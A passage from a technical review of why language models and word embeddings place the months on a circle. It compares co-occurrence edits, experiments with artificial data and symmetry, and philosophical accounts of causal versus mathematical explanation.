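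The words' representations matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that the models fail to use what they have learned. Neighbour mixing suggests a simpler explanation. In the examples, the word just before "city" is no longer one of its neighbours on the grid, so the previous-token heads have nothing relevant to copy, and the map may not be available at that point.

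Some information about the graph must remain available, though, because the solved examples that Matsutani and colleagues added to their prompts helped models with a two-step rule. Lepori and colleagues had also tried adding successful examples, but these didn't improve results much. Repeating the head removals on prompts where the examples help would show whether the models then rely on the same previous-token heads or on another mechanism.

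## Removing the months' shared statistics from a corpus

To find out why training produced a circle of months, an experimenter has to change the model's training text. The obvious change is to remove the pattern that is thought to cause the circle. If the months form a circle because January appears near February more often than near July, the circle should disappear once all pairs of months appear together equally often.

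### Analogies without their examples

Researchers first tried this kind of removal on word analogies, such as "Paris is to France as Berlin is to Germany". Word vectors might be able to complete these because some sentences mention a capital together with its country. *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020) tested this by deleting such sentences and retraining word2vec from scratch.

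The researchers used about 3 billion words of web text and 26 relations, such as countries and their capitals. For each relation, they made a version of the corpus without any sentence that contained both words of a known pair, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal". A stricter version also left out sentences with any two words from the relation's list, such as "Lisbon" and "France". Deleting sentences also makes the words rarer, so in matching versions they replaced each deleted sentence with two new ones, each containing one of the two words. The table gives the percentage of analogies completed correctly using the retrained vectors.

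| Relation | Original text | Pairs deleted | Pairs replaced | Any two words deleted | Any two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 49.4 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Family members | 91.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| People and their occupations | 45.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| Opposites such as "before" and "after" | 27.6 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 35.1 |
| Average of six relations in Google's test set | 51.9 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |

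Most of the ability remained. Accuracy on world capitals fell by more than a third, but some of the errors were near misses. In the analogy from Australia and Canberra to Spain, for example, the correct answer, Madrid, ranked fifth, behind other Spanish cities such as Barcelona and Valencia.

For occupations, the harsher deletion removed about a million sentences and cut accuracy from 45.1% to 12.0%. With replacement sentences, accuracy fell only to 34.9%, so most of the drop came from having less text about these people and occupations. Anyone who deletes sentences about months will also need replacement sentences as a control.

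Chiang and colleagues suggest that the vectors capture information about each word separately. Even if no sentence linked Madrid to Spain, "Madrid" would still appear near words about government buildings and European culture.

Korchinski and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. They describe each word by $d$ yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently. If every combination of attributes exists as a word, there are $2^d$ words. The table of log co-occurrence ratios, which is nearly the same as the matrix $M$, then has one eigenvector for each attribute. Every word contributes to each of these eigenvectors, so their eigenvalues grow in proportion to $2^d$.

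Removing one relation changes a single entry in each row, such as the entry for "queen" in the row for "king". Korchinski and colleagues show that this shifts an eigenvalue by at most about $\sqrt{2^d}$. With eight attributes, that is 16, while the eigenvalues are on the order of 256. The difference grows with each added attribute.

The actual shift can be much smaller. Suppose that words have eight attributes, and that two words co-occur 1.5 times as often for each attribute they share and half as often for each one they don't. Each attribute's eigenvalue is then about 141. Setting all the masculine–feminine pairs, such as "king" and "queen", to chance shifts these eigenvalues by about 2 and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. The eigenvalue for gender rises, because the co-occurrence of the two words in each pair no longer makes their representations more alike. A similar effect may explain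 why accuracy on opposites improved after the harsher removal.

The removal also creates many weak new eigenvectors unrelated to the attributes. Only vectors with many dimensions include them. In a Wikipedia table of 10,000 words, Korchinski and colleagues found that analogies survived the removal in vectors with a moderate number of dimensions but eventually broke down as the number grew high.

### Setting every pair of months to chance

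To remove the months' shared statistics, Karkada and colleagues started from the November 2023 version of English Wikipedia and kept the 25,000 most common words, which left 2.72 billion words of text. In the co-occurrence matrix, they set the 144 entries for pairs of months, including each month with itself, to zero, the value expected by chance. They left the other entries, about 625 million, unchanged. They then factorized the whole matrix to give each word a vector of 1,000 numbers.

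The months still formed a circle in calendar order, again with May left out of the principal components. The Gram matrix of the month vectors was also close to the original month-by-month table, although the factorization did not use those values.

The paper's abstract describes this perturbation as "removing all sentences in which two months co-occur", but its appendix describes only the edit to the matrix. The two are not equivalent, because deleting sentences would push the months' entries below 0, towards the minimum of −2. The 16-word counting window extends across sentence boundaries, so months in neighbouring sentences would still count as co-occurring, and not all entries would reach −2. Entries of −2 for every pair would push all the months apart equally, without imposing any order.

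Deleting sentences would also remove other evidence about the calendar. A sentence such as "The ski season runs from December to March" connects the two months with each other and with "ski". Deleting it weakens all three links, whereas the matrix edit weakens only the link between the months. Deletion is therefore a harsher test, and the circle could survive the edit but not the deletion. The analogy results make it likely that the circle would survive both, because Chiang and colleagues did delete sentences and retrain.

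Karkada and colleagues again calculated the vectors directly from the matrix and didn't retrain a language model. Their result shows that the rest of the matrix contains enough information to restore the circle, but not whether a language model would use that information in the same way.

### How other words restore the circle

The vector for December has to fit the table's entries pairing December with "ski", "beach" and thousands of other words, as well as with the other months. December and January have similar links to many seasonal words, so the factorization places them close together even when the entry pairing the two months contains no information.

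Prieto and colleagues found independent evidence of these links. They trained an autoencoder on Wikipedia text, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a middle layer of 1,000 numbers. The months formed a circle, and words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they tend to appear with. "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled out when added together.

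Karkada and colleagues then tested how few other words are enough to produce the circle. They factorized a small table containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the entries between months still set to zero. The months again formed a circle, this time with May included. With the number words from "one" to "seventeen" in place of the seasonal words, the months had no clear order. There were more number words than seasonal words, so the failure wasn't due to having too few words.

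With the 100 most seasonal words, the reconstruction was very close to the original. The Procrustes error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of helper words, so halving the error takes four times as many helpers. Averaging independent noisy measurements reduces error at the same rate, which suggests that each helper acts like another noisy measurement of the time of year. Words chosen at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly.

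The choice of helpers weakens this part of the experiment. Karkada and colleagues scored each word by how strongly its affinity with the months rose and fell once over the year, then kept the highest-scoring words. This score uses the calendar order that the helpers are supposed to recover. Among 25,000 words, some would fit a shuffled calendar fairly well by chance. A good control would be to choose the helpers using a shuffled order and check whether the months then form a circle in that order. The experiments with the full vocabulary and with random words avoid this problem, so they are better evidence.

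### A season shared by many words

To explain why the circle is so robust, Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a latent variable, meaning a hidden quantity that influences many words at once. Each word $i$ has a season $t_i$ when it is most common. At time of year $t$, its probability is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\bigl(1+g(t-t_i)\bigr)$$

where $g$ is highest at zero, falls off on both sides and averages zero over the year. The model assumes that, at any given time of year, words appear independently of one another. Averaging over the year gives

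$$P(i,j)=P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl(1+\tilde K(t_i-t_j)\bigr)$$

where $\tilde K$ depends only on how far apart the two words' seasons are. For example, if two words are each 50% more common than average at their peak and follow a sine wave over the year, they appear together 12.5% more often than chance when their peaks coincide. When their peaks are six months apart, they appear together 12.5% less often.

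In this model, translation symmetry applies to the whole seasonal vocabulary, and the months are only twelve of its words. The leading patterns are again a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per year. Their eigenvalues, and the gaps between those eigenvalues and the ones for other patterns, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words.

By contrast, the size of the edit is fixed. Every entry of the matrix lies between −2 and 2, so by Weyl's inequality, setting a twelve-by-twelve block to zero shifts each eigenvalue by at most 24. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, the edit turns an eigenvector by an angle of at most roughly the size of the edit divided by the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest other one. As the number of seasonal words grows, that angle approaches zero and the seasonal patterns barely change.

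The same holds when words also have other kinds of meaning. Karkada and colleagues combined the seasons with the yes-or-no attributes of the analogy model and found that the seasons and the attributes occupy orthogonal sets of components.

This argument needs two qualifications before we apply it to Wikipedia. The theorem limits the change to an eigenvector as a whole, but the months are only a few of its entries. If there are 1,000 equally seasonal words, the twelve months account for about 11% of the eigenvector's length, so a 1% change overall could be a change of nearly 10% for the months. The conclusion still holds for a large enough vocabulary, but the upper bound on the months' error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of words, which is also the rate at which the measured error fell.

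The helpers' seasonality also matters, not just their number, and "December" is probably much more seasonal than most words. Consider a simple version of the model, where seasonality follows a sine wave and the months and helpers are evenly spread over the year. If the helpers are as seasonal as the months, ten of them restore the circle to 64% of its original radius in the two leading components, a hundred restore it to 91%, and a thousand to 99%. But if each helper is only a tenth as seasonal as a month, a thousand of them restore no more of the radius than ten that are as seasonal as the months.

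The Wikipedia experiment suggests that the 144 edited entries did not matter a great deal, although they could have despite being so few. If the restored Gram matrix matches the original in size as well as pattern, this simple model implies that the rest of the vocabulary supplies as much seasonal information as a hundred or more month-like words.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

No set of vectors can reproduce the edited table exactly. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so a zero in that position requires a vector of length zero. Its inner product with "ski" would then also be zero, but that entry in the table is not. Any approximation that reflects the links to seasonal words must give the months' vectors nonzero length, and those links then determine the vectors' positions.

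Karkada and colleagues report that the circle survives with a moderate number of dimensions. In the simple sine-wave model, it also survives with as many dimensions as words, but it can be up to 41% too large. The extra dimensions include components with negative eigenvalues. The researchers' formula treats these eigenvalues as positive, so the components enlarge the circle instead of cancelling it. With fewer dimensions, these components drop out and the circle is about the right size.

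Real text has many other patterns that could obscure the seasonal one in longer vectors. When Prieto and colleagues enlarged the middle layer of their autoencoder, the month vectors became nearly orthogonal and lost their ordered structure, while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order. Karkada and colleagues also found that low-dimensional word embeddings gave a more faithful map of the US states. Repeating the month removal with vectors of several lengths would show how much the result depends on using 1,000 dimensions.

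### What the edit tested

The edit removed the pattern that gave the months an order without breaking the translation symmetry. The edited block is more symmetric than the original, like the earlier table of six equally similar words. The circle's survival therefore doesn't show that it can persist when the symmetry is broken.

If the months' own block determined their geometry, the edit should have left them in no particular order. The circle survived, which is strong evidence against that explanation, at least for vectors of moderate dimension. This result supports the explanation that the geometry comes from a seasonal pattern across the whole vocabulary, of which the months' links to one another are a small part.

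Storan and colleagues derive the circle from the months' twelve-by-twelve block alone. Their predictions work well on ordinary text, but both explanations make the same predictions there, because the block and the rest of the vocabulary follow the same seasons. We therefore can't tell from the close match in angles whether the block or the rest of the vocabulary determines the geometry of trained vectors.

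The months' shared statistics alone can also produce a circle. Prieto and colleagues found one by applying PCA directly to the occurrences of the twelve month words. Text therefore reflects the calendar in at least two ways, through the links between months and through their links to other words. Removing the links between months shows that the circle can form without them, but they may still contribute to it in unedited text.

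Translation symmetry may still explain the circle if it holds across the seasonal vocabulary, but this is harder to check than symmetry among the months alone. The calendar gives the distance between any two months, but the season of a word like "hurricane" has to be inferred from the text. An experimenter could estimate each word's season from half of the corpus, then use the other half to test whether the word's links to the months depend only on their distance from that season.

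### An edit that could break the circle

Testing the whole-vocabulary explanation would require weakening the seasonal signal across many words at once. Deleting some of the seasonal words probably wouldn't be enough. In the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, randomly removing 85% of the words eliminated more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, but analogies still worked well.

A better method would be to take each mention of a month that has no other month nearby and, with a fixed probability, replace it with a month drawn at random according to how common each month is. This keeps the months' frequencies about the same and leaves the links between months intact. Replacing half of these mentions roughly halves the strength of the links between months and seasonal words, such as the link between December and "ski".

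Raising the share of altered mentions in steps would be more informative than a single drastic edit. In the simple sine-wave model, with many helpers and a moderate number of dimensions, the circle's radius is roughly proportional to the share of mentions left unaltered. If the months' own links determined the geometry, the circle would stay the same size.

But a circle could also shrink because the altered text is harder to learn from. An experimenter can guard against this by replacing each isolated month name according to a fixed shuffled calendar. For example, every isolated "January" becomes "June", and every isolated "June" becomes "October". The whole-vocabulary explanation then predicts a new circle in the shuffled order. The table compares the predictions for vectors of moderate dimension.

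| Change to the text or table | If the links between months determine the geometry | If the whole vocabulary determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the links between months to chance | No order | Circle in calendar order |
| Randomize half of the isolated months | Circle of the same size | Circle about half as large |
| Randomize all isolated months | Circle of the same size | Little or no order |
| Shuffle the isolated months consistently | Circle in calendar order | Circle in the shuffled order |

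Karkada and colleagues made only the first of these changes. No published study appears to have retrained a language model on text with the months' statistics altered in any of these ways. The closest experiment is the one described earlier, in which Fu and colleagues replaced every number in a model's training text with a random one.

A similar experiment with months in a language model could give different results from the word-embedding experiment. A language model also learns from word order, so it can learn which month comes next from a list such as "January, February, March", while a co-occurrence table records only that the three appear close together. If the model kept the calendar order after a consistent shuffle of the isolated months, the experimenter would need to shuffle such lists as well before concluding that the links between pairs of months were responsible for that order.

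## Training on artificial data with a chosen symmetry

Artificial data avoid the problem of other words restoring the calendar, and the experimenter can change their structure in small steps and retrain a network from scratch on each version. This also takes little computing time. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) compared five kinds of small network on a task with seven settings of its symmetry. The whole experiment takes about 90 minutes on one graphics processor.

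A drawback of artificial data is that it is unlike natural language. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on vocabularies of two or three tokens, whereas a modern language model has more than 50,000. Changing the data also tends to change the task, since a network that has to recall which item comes next on a ring benefits directly from learning the ring's structure.

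### Rings and trees in linear networks

This approach predates the work on large language models. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) considers a network that receives an item, such as "canary", and learns to predict its features, such as "can fly". The network has one hidden layer and is linear, meaning that it only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. The researchers placed the items on a graph and generated features so that nearby items tended to share them. They calculated how the hidden layer would develop for different graphs.

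A ring gives sine and cosine waves, as in the co-occurrence theory. A tree gives patterns that separate one branch from another, with the broadest distinctions first. The network and learning rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the data. These geometries are calculations, but simulations confirmed the learning equation behind them:

$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}$$

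Here $a(t)$ is the strength of one pattern after training for time $t$, $a_0$ is its initial strength, $s$ is its strength in the data, and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. Each pattern stays weak at first, then grows quickly. The time needed to learn a pattern is roughly proportional to $1/s$, so the circle should appear before the finer waves.

For example, the earlier ring of six words has two pairs of waves, with eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5. If the items' features have the same similarities as the words in this ring, $s$ is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so the second pair takes about 1.7 times as long to learn as the first. In the trained hidden layer, the first pair has 1.7 times the variance of the second, compared with three times in the data. In the word2vec theory, the representations would contain the same waves but keep the ratio of three.

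### Correlated features in autoencoders

Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to reconstruct their input, whatever its structure. This task does not require the order of the features, so the design is better than most at separating the effect of the data's statistics from the effect of that order being useful for the task.

The data generator picks one of twelve positions on a circle, blurs it slightly, and switches on each feature with a probability that depends on the feature's distance from that point. With the default settings, and ignoring the blur, the feature at the chosen position is on 95% of the time. Its neighbours are on 91% of the time, features 90° away 12%, and the opposite feature 0.1%.

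To change the correlations, the researchers replaced the circle with a figure of eight or a sphere and kept the rest of the generator the same. But with twelve evenly spaced features on the figure of eight, the formula gives no direction to the two at the crossing. These two switch on at random about 12% of the time, regardless of the others, so the data consist of ten features on a curve and two unrelated ones.

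As described earlier, the ring of features became a circle only when the middle layer was small. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours arrangements that follow the data's correlations, because they need smaller weights overall. Keeping twelve features separate and using the network's non-linearity to filter out interference requires squared weights that add up to about twelve, while projecting the features onto four shared dimensions requires a total of only four. In autoencoders trained on Wikipedia, clusters of related words weakened as the middle layer grew to 800 numbers, but adding weight decay brought them back.

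The same team also checked that the networks trained on clock arithmetic, whose data contained no correlations, use their circles. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the directions that encode the relevant sines and cosines, and to 3% when they removed those directions. For the map of US cities, accuracy fell from 98% to 93% and 22%, respectively.

Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether items with similar vectors also occur together in the data, to distinguish geometry that comes from correlations from geometry that helps with the task. This is easy with artificial data. In natural text, the months are correlated and calendar arithmetic is also useful, so finding the correlation doesn't rule out that the geometry helps with the task.

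### Facts in a cyclic order

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 numbered entities. They arranged the entities into three rings, each in a different random order. In each ring, eight relations link every entity to those one to four places away in either direction. The training text consists of walks such as "1 I_C4 4", which states that entity 4 is four places clockwise from entity 1 in the first ring.

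When the researchers fixed one relation and varied the entity, the activations formed a ring in the order that relation belongs to. They also confirmed that the model keeps the three orders independent. This is good evidence that the neighbour structure of the data determines the order of the ring, because the entities, network and type of symmetry were the same each time.

The model also filled in missing facts. The researchers left out some relations in one direction, so they appeared only as part of longer chains, and the model still answered 94% to 99% of questions about them correctly. This suggests it learned more than a list of separate facts. However, the task directly rewards recalling neighbours, so the experiment can't show whether statistics alone would produce the rings.

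*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) finds geometric representations even when the facts that a model memorises contain no statistical redundancy, so removing redundancy from the facts doesn't necessarily remove the geometry.

Nishi and colleagues then inserted facts that contradicted the ring. They did this with ROME, an editing method that changes a model's weights directly, without retraining. Their measure of distortion is

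$$R=\frac{\lVert D_*-D_\varnothing\rVert_F}{\lVert D_\varnothing\rVert_F}$$

where $D_\varnothing$ and $D_*$ are the tables of distances between entities before and after the edit, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Distance between old and new answers | Average distortion, edited order | Change in recall, order the editor was meant to preserve |
|---|---|---|
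| 1 place | 1.8 | −2 points |
| 2 places | 21.9 | −67 points |
| 3 places | 26.2 | about −75 points |
| 4 places | 27.9 | about −75 points |

Distortion increases with distance, but most of the increase occurs between one place and two. The measure also doesn't separate shape from size, so $R$ would be 1 if every distance doubled, even though the ring would still be perfect. The plots of the damaged rings also call for caution, because the researchers used the model's answers to help decide which points to treat as neighbours when drawing the plots.

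These edits are weak evidence about the effect of data. The training set contains 49,152 facts, and changing one of them before training would leave the rings almost exactly symmetric, so the co-occurrence theory would predict hardly any change in the geometry. Even edits that corrected a mistake, bringing the model's facts closer to the true ring, reduced its recall by about 22 percentage points, so the damage seems to come largely from the editing method.

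The same problem affects their experiment on months. They used a related method, MEMIT, to change 36 facts in Llama 3 8B Instruct, such as which month comes eight months after January. Each version moved every answer one, two or three months earlier. The circle of months became more distorted with the larger shifts, and the model's score on a general reasoning test fell gradually.

But the false facts have perfect translation symmetry, because every month's answer moves by the same amount. A model could fit them all by treating "eight" as "seven", "nine" as "eight" and "ten" as "nine" in these sentences, without changing how it represents the months. So broken symmetry in the false facts can't have caused the distorted circle.

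### Predicting the shape from the process behind the data

Shai and colleagues derive the expected geometry from the process that generates the text. One of their example processes emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Suppose an observer who knows the process, but not where it is in the cycle, sees a 1. This is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the random digit comes next with probability two-thirds. If a second 1 follows, the observer knows that the next digit is 0.

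The observer's probabilities form a belief state, $\eta$. Seeing a token $x$ updates it to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ and moving between hidden states, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Plotting every belief state that the observer can reach gives a predicted shape. Each point represents a context, not a word, so this theory covers something that the co-occurrence theory leaves out.

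Mess3 is a process with three hidden states and three tokens, and its predicted shape is an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on its output and, using linear regression, found the fractal in a two-dimensional plane of the 64-dimensional activations. It also appeared for held-out data when they fitted the regression to only 20% of the examples. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which context, the regression collapsed all the points towards the centre. The fractal is much better evidence than a circle would be, because smooth data don't produce fractals automatically.

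The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. No two bits are correlated, so pair counts cannot be used to predict a geometry. The process still has 36 belief states, and the transformer represented them. Distances between the belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between their representations, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for 31%.

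The researchers found this geometry only when they combined activations from all layers. The result limits what we can conclude from an intervention on pair statistics in a transformer, because longer patterns in the text may be responsible for a shape that survives after all the pair correlations are removed.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) made the data's structure more complex and then damaged it in steps. Each of their 432 tokens stands for a combination of five hidden symbols, one from each of five independent processes. The model receives only the token's number. Its activations should vary in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions if it represents the five processes together, but it needs only ten, two per process, if it represents them separately.

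After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but larger models with 480 gave similar results. The learned embeddings, which are fixed for each token, also matched the hidden structure, using about 12 dimensions. Three of the symbols have three possible values and two have four, so placing each symbol's values at the corners of a triangle or tetrahedron takes 12 dimensions in total.

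The researchers then replaced a share of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and ten dimensions are no longer enough for the best predictions. At every noise level, the models first settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later expanded into more dimensions only at higher noise levels.

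Larger changes to the training data produced larger changes in the geometry, which the researchers could predict. But the changes to the data broke the independence of the processes, not a symmetry. Each random token is equally likely to be any of the 432, so tokens that were interchangeable before still are. The experiment also shows that the stage of training matters, because early on the geometry would look much the same whether or not the data had changed.

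### When symmetric data do not give a symmetric result

Starting weights can spoil the match even in a linear network. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* shows that the weights of the first layer can take the form

$$W^1=Q\sqrt{A}\,V^{\mathsf T}$$

where $V$ contains the patterns in the data, $A$ their strengths, and $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The second layer can cancel $Q$, so it has no effect on the answers. If training starts from small random weights, $Q$ is close to a rotation and the geometry follows the data. From large random weights, two networks learned to give the same answers but arranged the items differently. Data from a perfect ring could then give a stretched circle, and retraining with other starting weights would give a different one.

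In *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) compare this problem with two others. A diffusion model generates data by learning to remove noise, and theirs is simple enough to solve exactly. In the basic case, the true data vary equally in every direction. They measure asymmetry by randomly rotating the learned weights and calculating how much the weights change.

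With unlimited data, the asymmetry of the starting weights disappears during training. With fewer samples $N$ than dimensions $D$, some of it remains, because the samples contain no information about the remaining directions. If there are half as many samples as dimensions, half of the initial squared error remains however long training lasts. A small sample from a symmetric source also isn't symmetric itself.

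The third problem is noise in the training target, which for any one example is correct only on average. This breaks the symmetry even when there are more samples than dimensions. After unlimited training without weight decay, its contribution to the error is proportional to

$$\frac{D}{N-D}$$

This equals 1 with twice as many samples as dimensions, 1/9 with ten times as many, and 10 with only 10% more. When only some dimensions share the symmetry, the error tends to be larger for smaller groups of dimensions, but the number of samples matters much more. A lopsided shape is therefore weak evidence of lopsided data unless the experimenter has trained on several samples of different sizes.

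Another kind of failure occurs when only part of the data is symmetric. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained networks on rotated images of handwritten digits. Nine digits appeared at every angle, and the tenth at every angle except upright. A network that had learned the general rule that rotation doesn't change a digit should recognise the tenth digit when it is upright. With eight angles, three common types of network did much worse on these missing images than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help.

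To explain this, Perin and Deny use a theory that treats very wide networks as kernel methods, which predict an item's label from its similarity to known items. Suppose that two classes, labelled +1 and −1, alternate around a ring, and one item's label is missing. If the table of similarities has the ring's symmetry, the prediction error is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1/\lambda_{\text{alt}}}{\text{average of }1/\lambda_k}$$

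where $\lambda_{\text{alt}}$ is the eigenvalue of the wave that alternates from item to item. An error below 1 means that the prediction has the correct sign.

Suppose six items are arranged in a ring, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.4 to its two neighbours and 0 to the rest. The method gets the missing item wrong, with an error of 2.9, because the item's neighbours belong to the other class. If the similarity is instead 0.2 for neighbours, 0.4 for items two places away and 0.1 for opposite items, the error falls to 0.57 and the answer is correct. The outcome depends on whether the missing item is more similar to its own class than to the other one, not on the ring symmetry, which is perfect in both cases.

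Accuracy rose gradually as Perin and Deny added more angles, with no sudden jump to suggest that the networks had learned the rule. They conclude that standard networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't already built into their design. They measured classification, not the geometry of representations, but their results are consistent with networks reproducing the similarities in their data and not extending a symmetry to items without those similarities.

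Nishi and colleagues' transformer filled in missing relations, but every entity in that experiment still appeared in many other facts that fixed its place on the ring. The upright digits had only the neighbouring angles to support them, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Adly's experiment used points around a centre, with labels that alternate by angle like the petals of a flower. Some networks averaged their answers over all the rotations that leave the pattern unchanged. As a control, Adly gave other networks the same number of copies, rotated by the wrong angle. These did worse than networks with no symmetry built in. This control is useful for testing any claim that symmetry helps, because it changes only the angle and keeps the amount of computation the same.

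Networks trained on all the correct rotations but tested on single points failed to reach the target accuracy where networks with built-in symmetry succeeded. Training scored only the average answer over the rotated copies, so the network never had to get any single copy right, and the result isn't clear evidence of another failure to learn from symmetric data. When Adly also averaged over the rotations in the test, the trained network matched the one with built-in symmetry exactly.

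### What each design changed

The table compares the main designs by what the experimenters varied.

| Study | What varied | Symmetry | Neighbours | Task | Response to gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* | Graph behind the items | Changed | Changed | Different features to predict | Not tested |
| Prieto and colleagues | Ring, figure of eight or sphere | Changed | Changed | Same: reconstruct the input | Not tested |
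| Nishi and colleagues, training | Order of the ring | Same | Changed | Different facts to recall | Not tested |
| Nishi and colleagues, editing | Facts written into the weights | Training data unchanged | Training data unchanged | Different answers | Mostly one jump |
| Shai and colleagues (2026) | Share of random tokens | Same | No graph | Different best predictions | More dimensions with more noise |
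| Perin and Deny | Number of angles | Finer rotations | Closer together | Same: name the digit | Gradual rise in accuracy |
| Vastola and Rajan | Number of samples | Same in the source, broken in the sample | No graph | Same: remove noise | Error peaks when samples equal dimensions |

Nishi and colleagues changed the neighbour structure most cleanly, because their three orders all have the same symmetry. Prieto and colleagues used the cleanest task, but they changed the symmetry and the neighbours together. None of these studies weakened a ring's symmetry while keeping its neighbours and then measured the geometry. Adly corrupted up to 30% of the training labels, which barely changed the estimated benefit of built-in symmetry. But the true pattern stayed perfectly symmetric, and a more cautious estimate is compatible with zero benefit.

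The closest evidence on gradual symmetry breaking comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies small networks that have to store more features than they have dimensions. When the features are independent, equally important and equally common, the network tends to arrange them in a regular shape. As the researchers made the features less equal, the shape deformed smoothly until a critical point, where it changed abruptly into a different one.

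The co-occurrence theory predicts only a gradual change in the representation as the data change, but a non-linear network with few dimensions might keep a nearly regular shape and then switch suddenly. An experiment with only one small change to the data could miss the effect, and one with only a large change wouldn't show whether the response was gradual or sudden.

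## Does a successful test show a cause or confirm a constraint?

In several of these experiments, such as those with hidden rings in prompts or training data, the geometry changed as predicted. This suggests that the structure of the data causes the geometry. But the prediction for a ring also relies on a theorem that no experiment could disprove. If a co-occurrence table has the symmetry of a ring, its principal components must be waves.

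The causal and constraint readings differ on which of these facts is the explanation. Philosophers of science have long argued about similar cases, such as knots that nobody can untie, and their arguments help show what a successful test supports.

### Causes as things an experimenter could change

The causal reading fits interventionism, the theory James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* summarises it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C. Hitchcock and Woodward describe such interventions as the ideal that controlled experiments try to approximate.

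By this standard, the kinks at the war years are weak evidence, because the wars changed much more than the symmetry. Placing words at random on a ring comes much closer to an intervention.

Interventionists hold that a good explanation shows how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. The eigenvalue formula does this for many conditions, such as a slower decline in co-occurrence or a stronger link between second neighbours.

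The relationship can be causal without being a law of nature. In one of Hitchcock and Woodward's examples, a plant's height depends on water and fertiliser according to a simple formula. The formula is far from a law, but it can still explain the plant's height if it correctly predicts the effect of some changes. The link between cyclic data and a circle is similar. Prieto and colleagues' non-linear autoencoders formed the circle only when the middle layer was small, so the link has a limited range, but it can still be causal within that range.

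### Facts that no experiment could change

*What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) argues that some explanations are not causal, because they show that the outcome was inevitable in a stronger sense than any causal law could make it. For example, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by three. A mathematical fact also explains why nobody has ever untied a trefoil knot without cutting it.

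Lange accepts that the number of strawberries is a cause of the failure. The mother would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, so the number passes Woodward's test. But in Lange's view, the number helps to explain the failure because it makes success mathematically impossible, not because it is a cause. An experimenter could therefore change the data and see the geometry change, and the outcome could still have a mathematical explanation.

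This account depends on what we take for granted when we ask the question. When we ask why nobody managed to cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, we mean those bridges in that layout, so an attempt during which one collapsed wouldn't have counted. On the constraint reading, we likewise take the table's ring symmetry for granted. The question is then why a system that encodes such a table places the months on waves, and the answer is that every ring-symmetric table can be broken down into waves.

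Lange's double pendulum gives the best argument for this reading. When one pendulum hangs from another, the pair can rest in at least four positions. We could show this for a particular pendulum by working out the forces, but a theorem shows it for all of them. The two angles that describe a double pendulum's position form a doughnut-shaped surface, and the theorem guarantees at least four resting positions on any such surface, even if the pendulum has springs or uneven weights. The similarity between different double pendulums is therefore not a coincidence, though it would look like one if we explained each pendulum by its own forces.

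The waves also appear in very different systems, including embeddings of months, embeddings of Bach's chords and small networks trained on artificial data. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the geometry largely follows from principles that don't depend on the task or architecture. They also point to grid cells, neurons that help mammals track their location, whose firing pattern resembles a sum of a few Fourier waves. Tracing the separate causal history of each system would not explain why the systems resemble each other.

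However, a double pendulum has two angles by definition, while a neural network need not encode a co-occurrence table. The theorem explains the shared waves only for systems that do. Lange allows the pendulum explanation to use Newton's second law because that law would hold whatever the forces were. No learning rule has a comparable status. Networks with different middle layers or starting weights can arrange the same data differently.

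The word "symmetry" can also mislead. Lange counts some symmetries in physics as constraints, such as the principle that the laws of nature are the same at all times, which explains why energy is conserved. The months' symmetry is only a regularity in what people happened to write, and Wikipedia's editors could break it by adding thousands of articles about summer festivals.

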